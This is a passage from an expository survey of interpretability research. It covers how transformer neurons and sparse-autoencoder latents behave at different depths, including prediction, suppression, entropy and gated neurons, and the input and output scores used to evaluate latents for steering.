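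These neurons are consistent with the architecture's limits, since even a blend of individual words carries a lot of information about the variety of English through spelling and place names. But they do not fit a simple progression from shallow patterns to semantic ones. How abstract a neuron's trigger is does not determine whether the trigger is the best description of the neuron. "Active on Commonwealth English" is more abstract than "active on *school*", but both describe input-tuned neurons.

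Early neurons' focus on particular kinds of token may be partly a product of next-token training. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary next-token models with versions trained further to fill in masked tokens. In an ordinary Llama model, 2,821 early neurons responded strongly to descriptive adjectives and similar words during a task about names, and over 1,000 responded to numerical or technical content during an arithmetic puzzle. After the further training, the largest categories typically had only 50 to 200 neurons each, and these neurons tended to respond to the broad genre of the text whatever the task.

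### Reading late neurons from their activating text

The text that activates an early neuron is good evidence about that neuron if you look beyond the top examples. For late neurons, this evidence is often ambiguous because what comes next in a text is closely related to what came before.

*Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that neurons specific to one language are rare in the early layers and most common in the later ones, for 21 languages and in every model tested, including Llama 3.1. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B they cluster at both ends of the network. Differences in how the neurons were selected may explain the conflict. In the 2026 paper, two selection methods picked 43 and 22 neurons from the first layer, with only one in common.

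Even if everyone agreed on where the language neurons are, their activations would not show what the late ones do. French text usually continues in French, so a neuron that recognises French and a neuron that promotes French words will be active on nearly the same passages. *Language Arithmetics* finds that tokens of the target language mostly emerge in layers 25 to 30 of the more English-centred models, which is also where the language neurons are. This overlap suggests that the late neurons help choose the output language, but it is weak evidence of a causal role.

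Input-tuned and output-tuned neurons are easier to tell apart when the current token and the next one differ in the relevant respect. In "The secretary near the cars", the latest noun is plural but the coming verb should be singular. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines neurons that matter for sentences of this form. At the first noun and the word after it, the important neurons are generally in the middle layers and encode the number of that noun. At the last noun, they are in very late layers and encode the number of the coming verb. A neuron in layer 29 is active just before forms of "be", whatever the language.

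Researchers can use activations to see that a neuron in a late layer is related to the next token if they label each position with the token that follows it. The usual automated descriptions don't reliably capture this relationship.

Knowing exactly when a late neuron is active can still lead to the wrong conclusion about its effect. Gurnee and colleagues found late neurons in GPT-2 whose output weights lower the score of every year, even though the neurons are active far more often when the next token is a year, such as "1970". Anyone who looked only at the activations would wrongly conclude that these neurons help the model predict years.

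## What neurons do to the output at each depth

Some neurons in GPT-2 suppress years, although the text that activates them suggests that they promote years. Gurnee and colleagues identified these neurons by their output weights, and their 2024 paper classifies all the neurons of several models in the same way. Because this method needs no text, it can cover a whole model and show at which depths neurons have a readable effect on the logits.

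### The shape of a logit effect

For a single neuron, the logit lens gives one number for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Nobody can read nearly 100,000 lists of that length, so Gurnee and colleagues summarise the shape of each list. If $\ell_t$ is the number for token $t$, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\mu$ is the mean of the list, the three statistics are

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t (\ell_t-\mu)^2, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{\ell_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{\ell_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

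The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how widely the tokens spread. Skew shows which side the extreme values lie on, and kurtosis shows how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, and a neuron raises ten of them by 1 and leaves the rest at 0. The mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0099, so each of the ten tokens lies 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of these distances over the whole vocabulary, which is about 98 here. The table compares this neuron with two others.

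| Effect on 1,000 tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raised by 1 | 0.0099 | 9.85 | 98 | Prediction |
| Ten lowered by 1 | 0.0099 | −9.85 | 98 | Suppression |
| 500 raised by 1, 500 lowered by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Partition |

A prediction neuron raises the scores of a small, coherent set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged, and a suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set. A partition neuron raises the scores of one part of the vocabulary and lowers those of the rest. In GPT-2 Medium, one prediction neuron raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, and one suppression neuron lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. One partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that do not, so it favors starting a new word over continuing the current one.

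Real neurons are noisier than the ones in the table. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score in the first row lowers the kurtosis from 98 to about 27. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers it to about 7, even though the ten tokens still stand five standard deviations above the noise. A neuron with that kurtosis would fall below the cutoff of 10 that Gurnee and colleagues use in part of their analysis. The statistics also don't show whether the ten tokens have anything in common. A person has to judge that, or an automatic test has to check for properties such as "is a year".

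### Prediction neurons, then suppression neurons

Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics for every neuron in the same five copies of GPT-2 Medium they had searched for universal neurons. They used the cosine similarity between the neuron's output vector and each token's unembedding vector, so vector length did not affect the results. From about the midpoint of the model, prediction neurons become steadily more common. At the very end, the balance shifts suddenly towards suppression neurons. The five copies agree closely, so this pattern is not an accident of one training run.

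Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same profile across depth in five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which suggests that it isn't just an accident of GPT-2's design. GPT-2, like OPT, uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so some of its apparent suppression neurons might only be erasing the current token from the residual stream. Pythia models use separate matrices.

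*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the count to 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Prediction neurons again appear around the midpoint. Their density peaks roughly 85% of the way through the model (about layer 27 of 32) and falls over about the last tenth of the layers. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers.

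The density of these neurons varies widely between models. In the best-performing Phi models, from Microsoft, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, presumably in the layers where each type is most common. These densities are five to eight times those in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia. Lad and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and the Phi models differ from the others in training data as well as performance. The paper also defines both types by "high" kurtosis without giving a threshold, so its percentages are hard to compare with those from other studies.

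Lad and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the residual stream after every layer and measured how far the resulting prediction was from the model's final one. The gap closes fastest in the layers where prediction neurons become more common. It closes more slowly in Phi-1, which has fewer prediction neurons than the later Phi models. This fits the idea that prediction neurons are largely responsible for turning features into a next-token prediction, but the support is weaker than it looks because both measurements depend on the unembedding. If the vectors in the later layers became better aligned with the unembedding for any reason, more neurons would count as prediction neurons and the logit lens would come closer to the final prediction.

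### Suppressing tokens that are likely to come next

A neuron that lowers the score of every year can be active just when a year is about to appear. To explain this, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons are active when a token from their set is plausible but not certain. Such a neuron would be active before most years and in few other places, so its activation would correlate with years even though it lowers their scores.

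This could improve the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. Suppose the prediction neurons together give a year a probability of 90% in contexts where a year follows only 70% of the time. Lowering the logits of all years by about 1.35 would reduce the probability to 70%. The model's loss would rise a little when a year does follow, but it would fall by more when one does not.

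GPT-2 also has many neurons of both types for the same set of tokens, including several for years. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign of an ensemble, in which many neurons make partly independent estimates. Their errors would tend to cancel in the sum, as they do when one averages several thermometers. The two interpretations are compatible, since an ensemble should be easier to calibrate if some of its neurons lower a year's probability while others raise it.

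Lad and colleagues tested the ensemble idea on tokens ending in "-ing". They trained simple classifiers on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons for such tokens, taken one token before the end of a 24-token passage, to predict whether the last token would end in "-ing". The best single predictors were suppression neurons, some of which did about as well as the model. Groups of neurons did better than single neurons and sometimes better than the model. The classifiers' task was easier than the model's, because they were trained on labelled examples to make a single yes-or-no decision. Still, the result confirms that suppression neurons carry accurate information about the tokens they suppress. Testing whether the model's calibration depends on these neurons would require an experiment that removes them.

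These findings revised the account in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). Gurnee and colleagues narrow the title's claim to the late layers and add that these layers suppress concepts as well as promote them. They propose that a model first assembles candidates for the next token and then sharpens or tempers the result at the very end.

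Suppression neurons may also help explain the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed, where later blocks made up for part of the loss after the researchers removed an earlier one. If a late neuron lowers the score of whichever year the model scores highest, removing the support for that year should also weaken the suppression. The year's score would then fall by less than expected, even though no part of the model had repaired the damage.

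### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some last-layer neurons have almost no logit effect by these measures but still matter. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium while looking at neurons with unusually large weights. It has the 15th-largest weights in the model, but its logit effect has the lowest variance of all. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that still has them is probably useful.

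What Gurnee and colleagues call an entropy neuron acts through the final normalisation. It writes a long vector in a direction to which the unembedding barely responds. This adds almost nothing to any token's score, but it makes the final vector larger, so the normalisation shrinks everything else. If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. Doubling the divisor halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the prediction is less certain, so its entropy is higher. Forcing one such neuron to higher activations raised the entropy and left the rank of the correct token mostly unchanged. A neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy.

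To test what neurons do in ordinary text, which forced activations don't show, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, replaced each neuron's activation with its average over a large sample of text. They measured the change in the model's loss, once with the normalisation's divisor free to adjust and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

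Stolfo and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the entropy neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions to which the unembedding responds least. Its response to those directions is almost zero. The larger models they examined, up to Llama 2 7B, contain similar neurons.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to hedge against confident mistakes. In one passage, the model wrongly and confidently predicts that "Mes" will continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's activity limits the rise in loss. When the model is right, the same neuron slightly increases the loss. The neuron also reduces confidence in repeated text, where models become very sure of the next token. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. When they capped the neuron's activation during the copy at its average from the first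 pass, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, meaning the model became much more confident.

A second family, which Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons, changes the model's confidence by adjusting the logits themselves. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in ordinary text. One in the last layer of Pythia-410M moves the model's prediction towards the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible guess when the context gives little help. It does this by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones, so Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model normally predicts common tokens more often than their frequencies justify.

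Entropy neurons and token frequency neurons are explained much better by their effects on the output than by the varied contexts in which they are active. They are not output-tuned in the strict sense, though, because no short list of tokens describes either kind.

### Gated neurons

GPT-2 and Pythia have neurons with one input vector. Most recent open models use gated neurons, which have two. In the version that Llama uses, the activation is

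$$n_j = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}^j \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}^j \cdot x)$$

where Swish is a function much like GeLU. The first factor opens or closes the gate, and the second sets the size and sign of the activation. A gated neuron can therefore have a strongly negative activation, in which case the model subtracts the output vector instead of adding it. A neuron whose output vector points towards "review" might promote "review" in one context and suppress it in another, and its output weights alone cannot settle which is more usual.

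Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compare a neuron's output vector with what it reads, mainly using the cosine similarity between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$. A neuron with a similarity well above zero adds more of what it has found in the stream (enrichment), while one with a similarity well below zero removes some of what it has found (depletion). They count a similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 as clearly different from zero.

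In all 12 models examined, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, the median similarity between neurons' input and output vectors is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, is typical. A quarter of its neurons write along a direction they also read, and the share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. In more than 80% of these neurons, the input and output vectors line up while the gate vector points in a different direction. Depletion, in which neurons write opposite to a direction they read, is concentrated in the last few layers.

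The alignment is rarely close to perfect, so most enrichment neurons seem to add something related to what they detect. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". They hypothesize that enrichment neurons add to the model's representation of the things a text mentions, and that depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. Their detailed case studies come from the last few layers of OLMo-7B, although most enrichment neurons are in much earlier layers, and they leave neuron-removal experiments to future work.

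The distinction between input and output is less clear in one of these case studies. An enrichment neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B is active when "review" is already present in the residual stream, and it then promotes "review". The text need not contain the word, because the neuron responds to the model's own provisional prediction. For instance, it is active at the line break after the description of an e-book, where a review often follows.

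Depletion also differs from suppression, because it compares what a neuron writes with what it reads, while suppression is about which tokens become less likely. One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B is active when the stream leans towards "today" or "nowadays" and away from "these". It removes the lean away from "these" and so promotes "these", which makes sense before "days". When Gerstner and Schütze sorted the model's neurons by both schemes, none of the 243 clearest depletion neurons counted as a suppression neuron, while 73 counted as prediction neurons. The exact numbers mean little, because Gerstner and Schütze had to guess the usual sign of each neuron's activation from its weights.

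Models without gates show nearly the reverse pattern. In GPT-2, the neurons that write against what they read are mostly in the earlier layers, and in OPT many early token detectors suppress the tokens they detect. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) trained models with ungated neurons from scratch and found that 83% of the neurons in the largest model, which has 405 million parameters, write against the direction they read. In the smaller models, neurons that reinforce what they read are almost absent until about the middle layers and make up between a quarter and a half of the neurons in later layers.

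Part of the contrast may come from the measurement. Comparing $w_{\text{in}}$ with $w_{\text{out}}$ assumes that the gate's contribution is positive, but Swish gives slightly negative values when the gate is nearly closed, which reverses the neuron's effect. Oh and colleagues averaged each neuron's actual response over a sample of text. In the first layers of OLMo-1B, one of the 12 models above, they found that neurons whose weights suggest enrichment on average oppose what they read. These averages include many tokens at which a neuron is barely active, so they may not reflect its effect when it is most active. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any profile of gated neurons based on weights alone.

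### The neurons that fit no class

Most neurons in most models fit none of these types. Gerstner and Schütze applied the classes of Gurnee and colleagues to OLMo-7B and could place only 2,735 of its 352,256 neurons, or 0.8%:

| Type | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 1,319 |
| Suppression | 410 |
| Partition | 1,000 |
| Entropy | 2 |
| Attention deactivation | 4 |

Prediction and suppression neurons were again mostly in the final layers, and partition neurons were too, though less consistently. The totals depend heavily on choices that Gerstner and Schütze made by hand. They fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000, then set the kurtosis cut-off for prediction and suppression neurons high enough that no neuron fell into both groups. The resulting cut-off was about 234, far above the 10 that Gurnee and colleagues used. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a neuron that raised more than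 about 200 of them equally would miss this cut-off even if it had no effect on the rest.

Different cut-offs could explain some of the gap between OLMo-7B and the Phi models, in which the two main types seem to make up as much as 40% of a layer. The order in which the types appear across layers is a more reliable finding than any count, because it has held across different cut-offs and model families.

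A neuron may also have low kurtosis because it promotes several unrelated sets of tokens. In the vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a neuron that raises twenty different sets of ten tokens has a kurtosis of 3.25, barely above that of a normal distribution, even if each set is coherent. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, developed a method to separate such mixtures. It searches near a neuron's weight vector for directions with higher kurtosis. Each time it finds one, it masks the tokens responsible and searches again.

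They tried this on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To see what a neuron's output vector held, they put it into a prompt that makes the model repeat its input, and collected the words it produced. Removing one of the directions from the vector cut the frequency of that direction's tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different direction raised it slightly. An ordinary neuron's output vector can therefore hold several readable sets of tokens that the model can tell apart, though this doesn't show that the neuron changes the probability of those tokens in normal text.

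Avrahamy and colleagues also checked the depth profile in a larger model, which few recent studies have done. They tracked neuron kurtosis over the training of OLMo-2-7B and found that it rises sharply early on and is concentrated in the middle and final layers. This agrees with older results from GPT-2 and Pythia and confirms that the model learns this profile.

All these classifications are based on weights, so they cover only a neuron's direct effect on the logits and ignore how often and how strongly the neuron activates. Oh and colleagues came closer to measuring how neurons are used. In three copies of their 405-million-parameter model, they recorded how much each neuron changed the next-token logits in the contexts that activate it, and counted a neuron if the change was at least a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits. One in twelve neurons met this threshold, and five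 in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. That is about 28% of the neurons in the last quarter and 2% of the rest.

Seven in ten neurons had little effect on the logits but wrote output that opposed what they had read, and neurons in later layers responded to the change. A list of promoted tokens therefore describes an effect that these neurons barely have. The layers in between also weaken their contributions. Relative to what the residual stream alone would have carried forward, about three fifths of what a neuron wrote remained after four layers, and about one fifth remained after twelve.

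## Input and output scores for dictionary latents

Most studies of neurons look at either the text that activates a neuron or the tokens that its weights favour. For dictionary latents, Arad and colleagues devised two scores that compare both with the same short list of tokens. These scores separate the "primary" latent from the "hair" latent.

### Building the scores

The list contains the 20 tokens that rank highest when the researchers apply the logit lens to a latent's decoder vector. The top five tokens are all forms of "hair" for the "hair" latent and all spellings of "primary" for the "primary" latent.

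The input score compares this list with the text that activates the latent. Neuronpedia stores sentences in which each latent is strongly active. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 of them per latent and noted the token with the highest activation in each sentence. The score is the share of these tokens that appear in the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{top activating tokens that are in the list}}{\text{all top activating tokens}}$$

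The "primary" latent scores 0.822, which would correspond to 37 matches in 45 sentences. Most of the published scores are multiples of 1/45. The list has only 20 tokens, so a token that recurs in several sentences must count each time. The "hair" latent scores 0 because none of its sentences has its highest activation on a token from the list.

The output score needs a single neutral prompt, "In my experience,". The researchers run the model once as usual and once with the latent amplified:

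$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + 10\,a_{\max}$$

Here $a_{\max}$ is the activation of whichever latent is most active on the prompt. If that is 50, the activation of the tested latent rises by 500. In each run, they find the listed token that the model ranks highest and weight its probability $p$ by its rank $r$ in the vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. The score is the change in this weighted probability:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

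The weighting makes little difference to high scores. Gemma-2 has about 256,000 tokens, and a token with a probability of at least 1% can rank no lower than 100th, so its weight is at least 0.9996. The original probability of the listed tokens after a neutral prompt is usually negligible, so a high output score is close to the probability of one of those tokens under amplification. For the "hair" latent, which scored 0.808, that probability was about 81%. For the "primary" latent, it rose by about 0.000005.

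### The profile in Gemma-2

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which makes 2,600 latents in one model and 4,200 in the other. The autoencoders describe the residual stream and have about 16,000 latents each. The two models have much the same profile:

| Relative depth | Layers in the 2B model | Layers in the 9B model | Input score | Output score |
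|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0–12 | 0–20 | High | Near zero |
| 50% to 66% | 13–16 | 21–27 | Low | Low |
| From 66% | 17–25 | 28–41 | Near zero | Much higher |

The profile describes the median latent in each layer, and single latents often depart from it. Here are six from the 2B model:

| Layer | Top of the logit-lens list | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | have, has | 0.911 | 0.126 |
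| 8 | primary | 0.822 | 0.000005 |
| 16 | exposure | 0.8 | 0 |
| 18 | contact | 0.867 | 0.215 |
| 19 | crime, corruption | 0 | 0.451 |
| 22 | hair | 0 | 0.808 |

The "exposure" latent is as clear an input latent as "primary", although it sits more than 60% of the way through the model. About 60% of the latents have output scores below 0.01.

Part of the rise in output scores at the end follows from how the test works. In the last layer, adding ten times the strongest activation outweighs the rest of the residual stream. The final normalisation then shrinks the result to its usual size, and the unembedding turns it into logits. This is almost the same calculation that produced the list, so the token at the top of the list will nearly always rank first, and the score depends only on how far it stands above the others. In earlier layers, later blocks can respond to the amplified latent and change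 the result, so the score measures how much of the direct effect remains. This does not explain why output scores start to rise with a third of the model's layers remaining, or why input scores have already fallen by then.

### Latents with two high scores

Most latents score high on at most one side, but a few hybrids score high on both. When the researchers amplified one of these hybrids, the "contact" latent in layer 18, the model wrote "lenses", a word further down the same list, instead of "contact". Similarly, the "have" latent made the model write "been", a latent for "enter" in layer 13 produced "into", and one for "missions" in layer 20 produced "statement".

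To test whether this was a general pattern, Arad and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If "contact" and "lenses" each made up one word in 10,000 and the pair occurred once in a million words, the pair would be 100 times as common as expected by chance, and its PMI would be the logarithm of 100. The researchers measured the PMI between the tokens that the amplified model wrote and the top token in the latent's list. For latents with a high output score and a low input score, the average PMI was negative, because these latents mostly make the model write the top token itself, and a word rarely follows itself. For latents with an input score of at least 0.1, the PMI was clearly higher, whatever their output score. The word corpus had PMI values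 for only 100 to 200 pairs per model.

So the hybrids resemble the "primary" latent, which made the model write "school". The only difference may be that "lenses" is among the 20 tokens listed for the "contact" latent, while "school" presumably isn't among the 20 for "primary". If "school" were on that list, "primary" would probably have had a high output score. Whether a latent counts as a hybrid can therefore depend on whether a common next word is among its top 20 tokens.

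The hybrids aren't an artefact, because the decoder vector of the "contact" latent does point towards "lenses". The latent therefore raises the score of "lenses" directly as well as through later layers. In effect, it implements a small rule that "lenses" follows "contact". Like the base64 neuron in the one-layer model, it is both input-tuned and output-tuned. Hybrids are less useful for steering than their output scores suggest, because someone who amplifies the "contact" latent to get text about contact will get text about lenses.

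### What a low input score means

The input score measures whether a latent promotes the token that activates it, not how well the activating text explains the latent. A latent that behaved like the late neuron that activates on "st" and promotes "rag" would have an input score of 0, even though its trigger is exact, because "st" is not among the tokens it promotes.

Other input-tuned units would also fail the test. Some neurons in GPT-2 Medium depend on the previous token and others on the position in the text, so the token on which they are most active could be almost anything. A latent for military topics might be most active on dozens of different words, too many for a list of 20.

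Simple triggers still occur in late layers, even though input scores there are close to zero. *ScopeSAE* (2026) presents a method that finds latents for a whole model and selects a layer for each token. For latents that respond to token-level and syntactic patterns, which one would expect to find in early layers, the method selected deep layers most often, in 40.1% of cases. For latents that respond to families of related words, it selected mostly shallow layers, but deep ones in 34.8% of cases.

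The high input scores in early layers also have a partly technical explanation. A residual-stream autoencoder has to reproduce its input, so the direction that a latent writes tends to resemble the direction it reads. Liu and Deng found that the cosine similarity between the two in Gemma-2-9B averages about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in the early ones. Early in the model, the stream still contains much of the current token's embedding, so a latent that detects "primary" there will write something close to the embedding of "primary". Since Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the logit lens turns this vector back into "primary".

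A common objection to the scores is that the logit lens is hard to read in early layers. When *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applied the lens to the early residual stream, rare tokens dominated the top predictions, most likely just because the great majority of tokens are rare. Arad and colleagues reply that many of their early latents still have coherent lists of top tokens, as the input scores show. One latent in layer 0 has "she", "It" and "we" near the top of its list and is active on "He" and "She". Another, in layer 1, has variants of "delta" on its list and is active on the symbol Δ in formulas.

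The reply shows that these lists are not noise, but it doesn't establish the paper's claim that the latents promote the listed tokens. In Gemma, a list can be coherent simply because it names the token the latent detects, and the output scores in the same layers are close to zero.

### A model with separate matrices

Llama-3.1-8B is a useful comparison because it has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Liu and Deng did not compute input scores for it, but they counted the latents in each layer whose lists of promoted tokens are coherent. A latent counted if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling, their embeddings were similar, and a few tokens stood out clearly from the rest of its top 100. They set the cut-off for each of all three criteria at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model.

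In the two Gemma-2 models, the share of latents that pass is high in the first layers, falls towards the middle and rises again at the end. It averages about a quarter over all layers. In Llama, the share starts near zero and climbs steadily to more than half in the last layer.

Liu and Deng then did the same for the input side, comparing each latent's encoder vector with the embedding matrix. In Gemma, this gave another U-shaped curve, as expected when the input and output sides share a matrix. In Llama, the share of matching latents was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. So Llama's early latents do match recognisable tokens, but only when compared with the embedding matrix.

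The output-side curves barely changed shape when Liu and Deng moved the cut-offs, while the input-side curves were somewhat more sensitive. When a language model was given the same lists without their scores, its judgments mostly matched the classification. This confirms only that the lists are coherent, not that the latents do what the lists suggest.

Early latents also match input tokens and late latents match output tokens in a second model family, under a different measure. But the input score defined by Arad and colleagues probably would not carry over to Llama. It should be close to zero in the early layers, where the unembedding gives no coherent token lists, even though the latents there are no less input-tuned than Gemma's. For models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, a fairer input score would take its 20 tokens from the encoder vector and the embedding matrix.

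Complete depth profiles of the two scores seem to exist only for Gemma-2. Researchers could produce others, since *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released residual-stream autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models.

Arad and colleagues also note that their results cover only the residual stream and may not apply to latents from MLP or attention blocks. The input score may not work for MLP latents because most token detectors in OPT write vectors that point away from the tokens they detect. An MLP latent that did the same would be clearly input-tuned but still score 0. Attention latents are harder to score because the standard autoencoders for Gemma's attention blocks describe a 2,048-dimensional vector inside the block, and one can't apply the unembedding to that vector directly.

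### Does the output score pick latents that steer?

Steering a model means changing its internal state so that it writes about a chosen concept, and one way to do this is to amplify a latent. Arad and colleagues wanted the output score to predict which latents would work.

With each latent amplified, the model continued 50 neutral openings by up to 20 tokens. The average number of the latent's listed tokens that appeared in each text was 0.5 to 0.6 over all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 over those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of latents at random, instead of by output score, made no real difference to the average.

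High output scores occur mostly in late layers, but selecting by output score works better than simply choosing late latents. When the researchers considered only layers 16–25 of the smaller model and 24–41 of the larger one, the average was about 0.8 without selection and again 1.1–1.4 with selection by output score. Depth thus accounts for part of the gain, but latents within the late layers also differ a great deal, and the score captures some of that difference.

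This test is not fully independent, because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and success. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, avoids the problem by having a language model rate each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction. In layer 20 of an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the overall rating from 0.293 to 0.546, and in layer 31 from 0.387 to 0.470. The two- to threefold improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to the lower ratings that the AxBench paper reported for this kind of steering. Discarding a latent also discards the concept paired with it, so the ratings before and after selection presumably cover different sets of concepts.

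Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, found a criterion that usually works better. It uses no list of tokens. They amplify a latent and measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changes, whichever token that is. With $p_{\max}$ as the probability of the most likely token, the change is

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\text{amplified}} + \log p_{\max}^{\text{original}}$$

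If amplification raises the top probability from 40% to 90%, $\Delta C$ is about −0.81. The researchers select latents with large changes in either direction. They trained 90 autoencoders of five designs on one middle layer in each of three models, then measured steering with AxBench's ratings:

| Model and layer | No selection | Output score | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
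| Qwen-2.5-3B, layer 17 | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Token confidence beat the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%. The abstract reports a 52.52% improvement, but that figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. The output score did better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and autoencoder design. Wang and colleagues also tried several groups of latents for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best, which may favour their criterion.

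All three layers are at or just before the middle of the network. In these layers, the token-confidence criterion selects latents that steer the text towards their concept but rank lower by output score. Some middle latents therefore have a usable effect on the output that the list of 20 tokens does not predict.

However, token confidence can't replace the output score as a definition, because it can't separate output-tuned latents from others. It shows that a latent strongly affects the next token, but not what the effect is. For example, it would probably rate the "primary" latent highly, since amplifying that latent makes the model very sure of "school".

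### Are low scores in the middle a blind spot?

The input score measures how well a list of 20 tokens matches what activates a latent, and the output score measures how well the same list matches what the latent does when amplified. When both scores are low, the list describes the latent poorly. The latent may do something unrelated to particular tokens, or a different list may describe it well.

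Liu and Deng provide evidence that some latents have functions unrelated to particular tokens. In an attention head, how much one position attends to another depends on how well the first position's query vector matches the second's key vector. Liu and Deng computed what each latent's decoder vector would contribute to the queries and keys of the next layer. They called a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, its query would give more than 95% of its attention to ten other latents. By this test, 40% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 54% in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama. Key hubs, which attract a large share of attention from at least ten latents, make up no more than about 6% of latents in any of the three models.

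The calculation makes each latent compete with every other latent in the dictionary, but only a small fraction are active at a time. Liu and Deng therefore also removed latents from the running model. Removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention pattern more than removing a latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. The median ratio between the two changes ranged from 43 to 2,161 across layers. For key hubs, the ratio ranged from 9 to 37.

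Latents in the middle layers probably direct attention, among other things, but this doesn't set them apart from other latents. In Gemma, latents align most strongly with the next layer's attention in the middle of the network, where coherent token lists are rarest. In Llama, the alignment is mostly negative, but its size also peaks in the middle. Both patterns fit the idea that middle latents direct attention instead of representing tokens. However, query specialists exist at every depth. In Gemma-2-9B, removing them had the largest effect at layer 5, the earliest layer tested, and less than a quarter of that effect at every other layer tested. Within a layer, latents with and without coherent lists also overlap considerably in how strongly they engage with attention.

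There is also evidence of a blind spot. Liu and Deng took latents with coherent lists, removed each one from the text on which it is most active, and recorded how much the logit of its top listed token changed. The medians for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Layer | Change in the top token's logit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 1.23 |
| 30 | 2.13 |
| 35 | 3.46 |
| 40 | 7.13 |

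For comparable latents without coherent lists, the logit change was never above 0.05. Latents with coherent lists changed the logit of their listed token by far more, even in layer 20, where their effect was smallest. Their effect rose steeply after layer 25, which agrees well with the rise of the output score in the same model.

The output score can easily miss a change of this size because it works with probabilities. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies a very small probability by about 2.7, so a token at one in a million would rise to 2.7 in a million, and the score would still round to zero. A prompt that has nothing to do with the latent makes this more likely. (Liu and Deng report only the size of each change, so some latents may have lowered the token's logit while active.)

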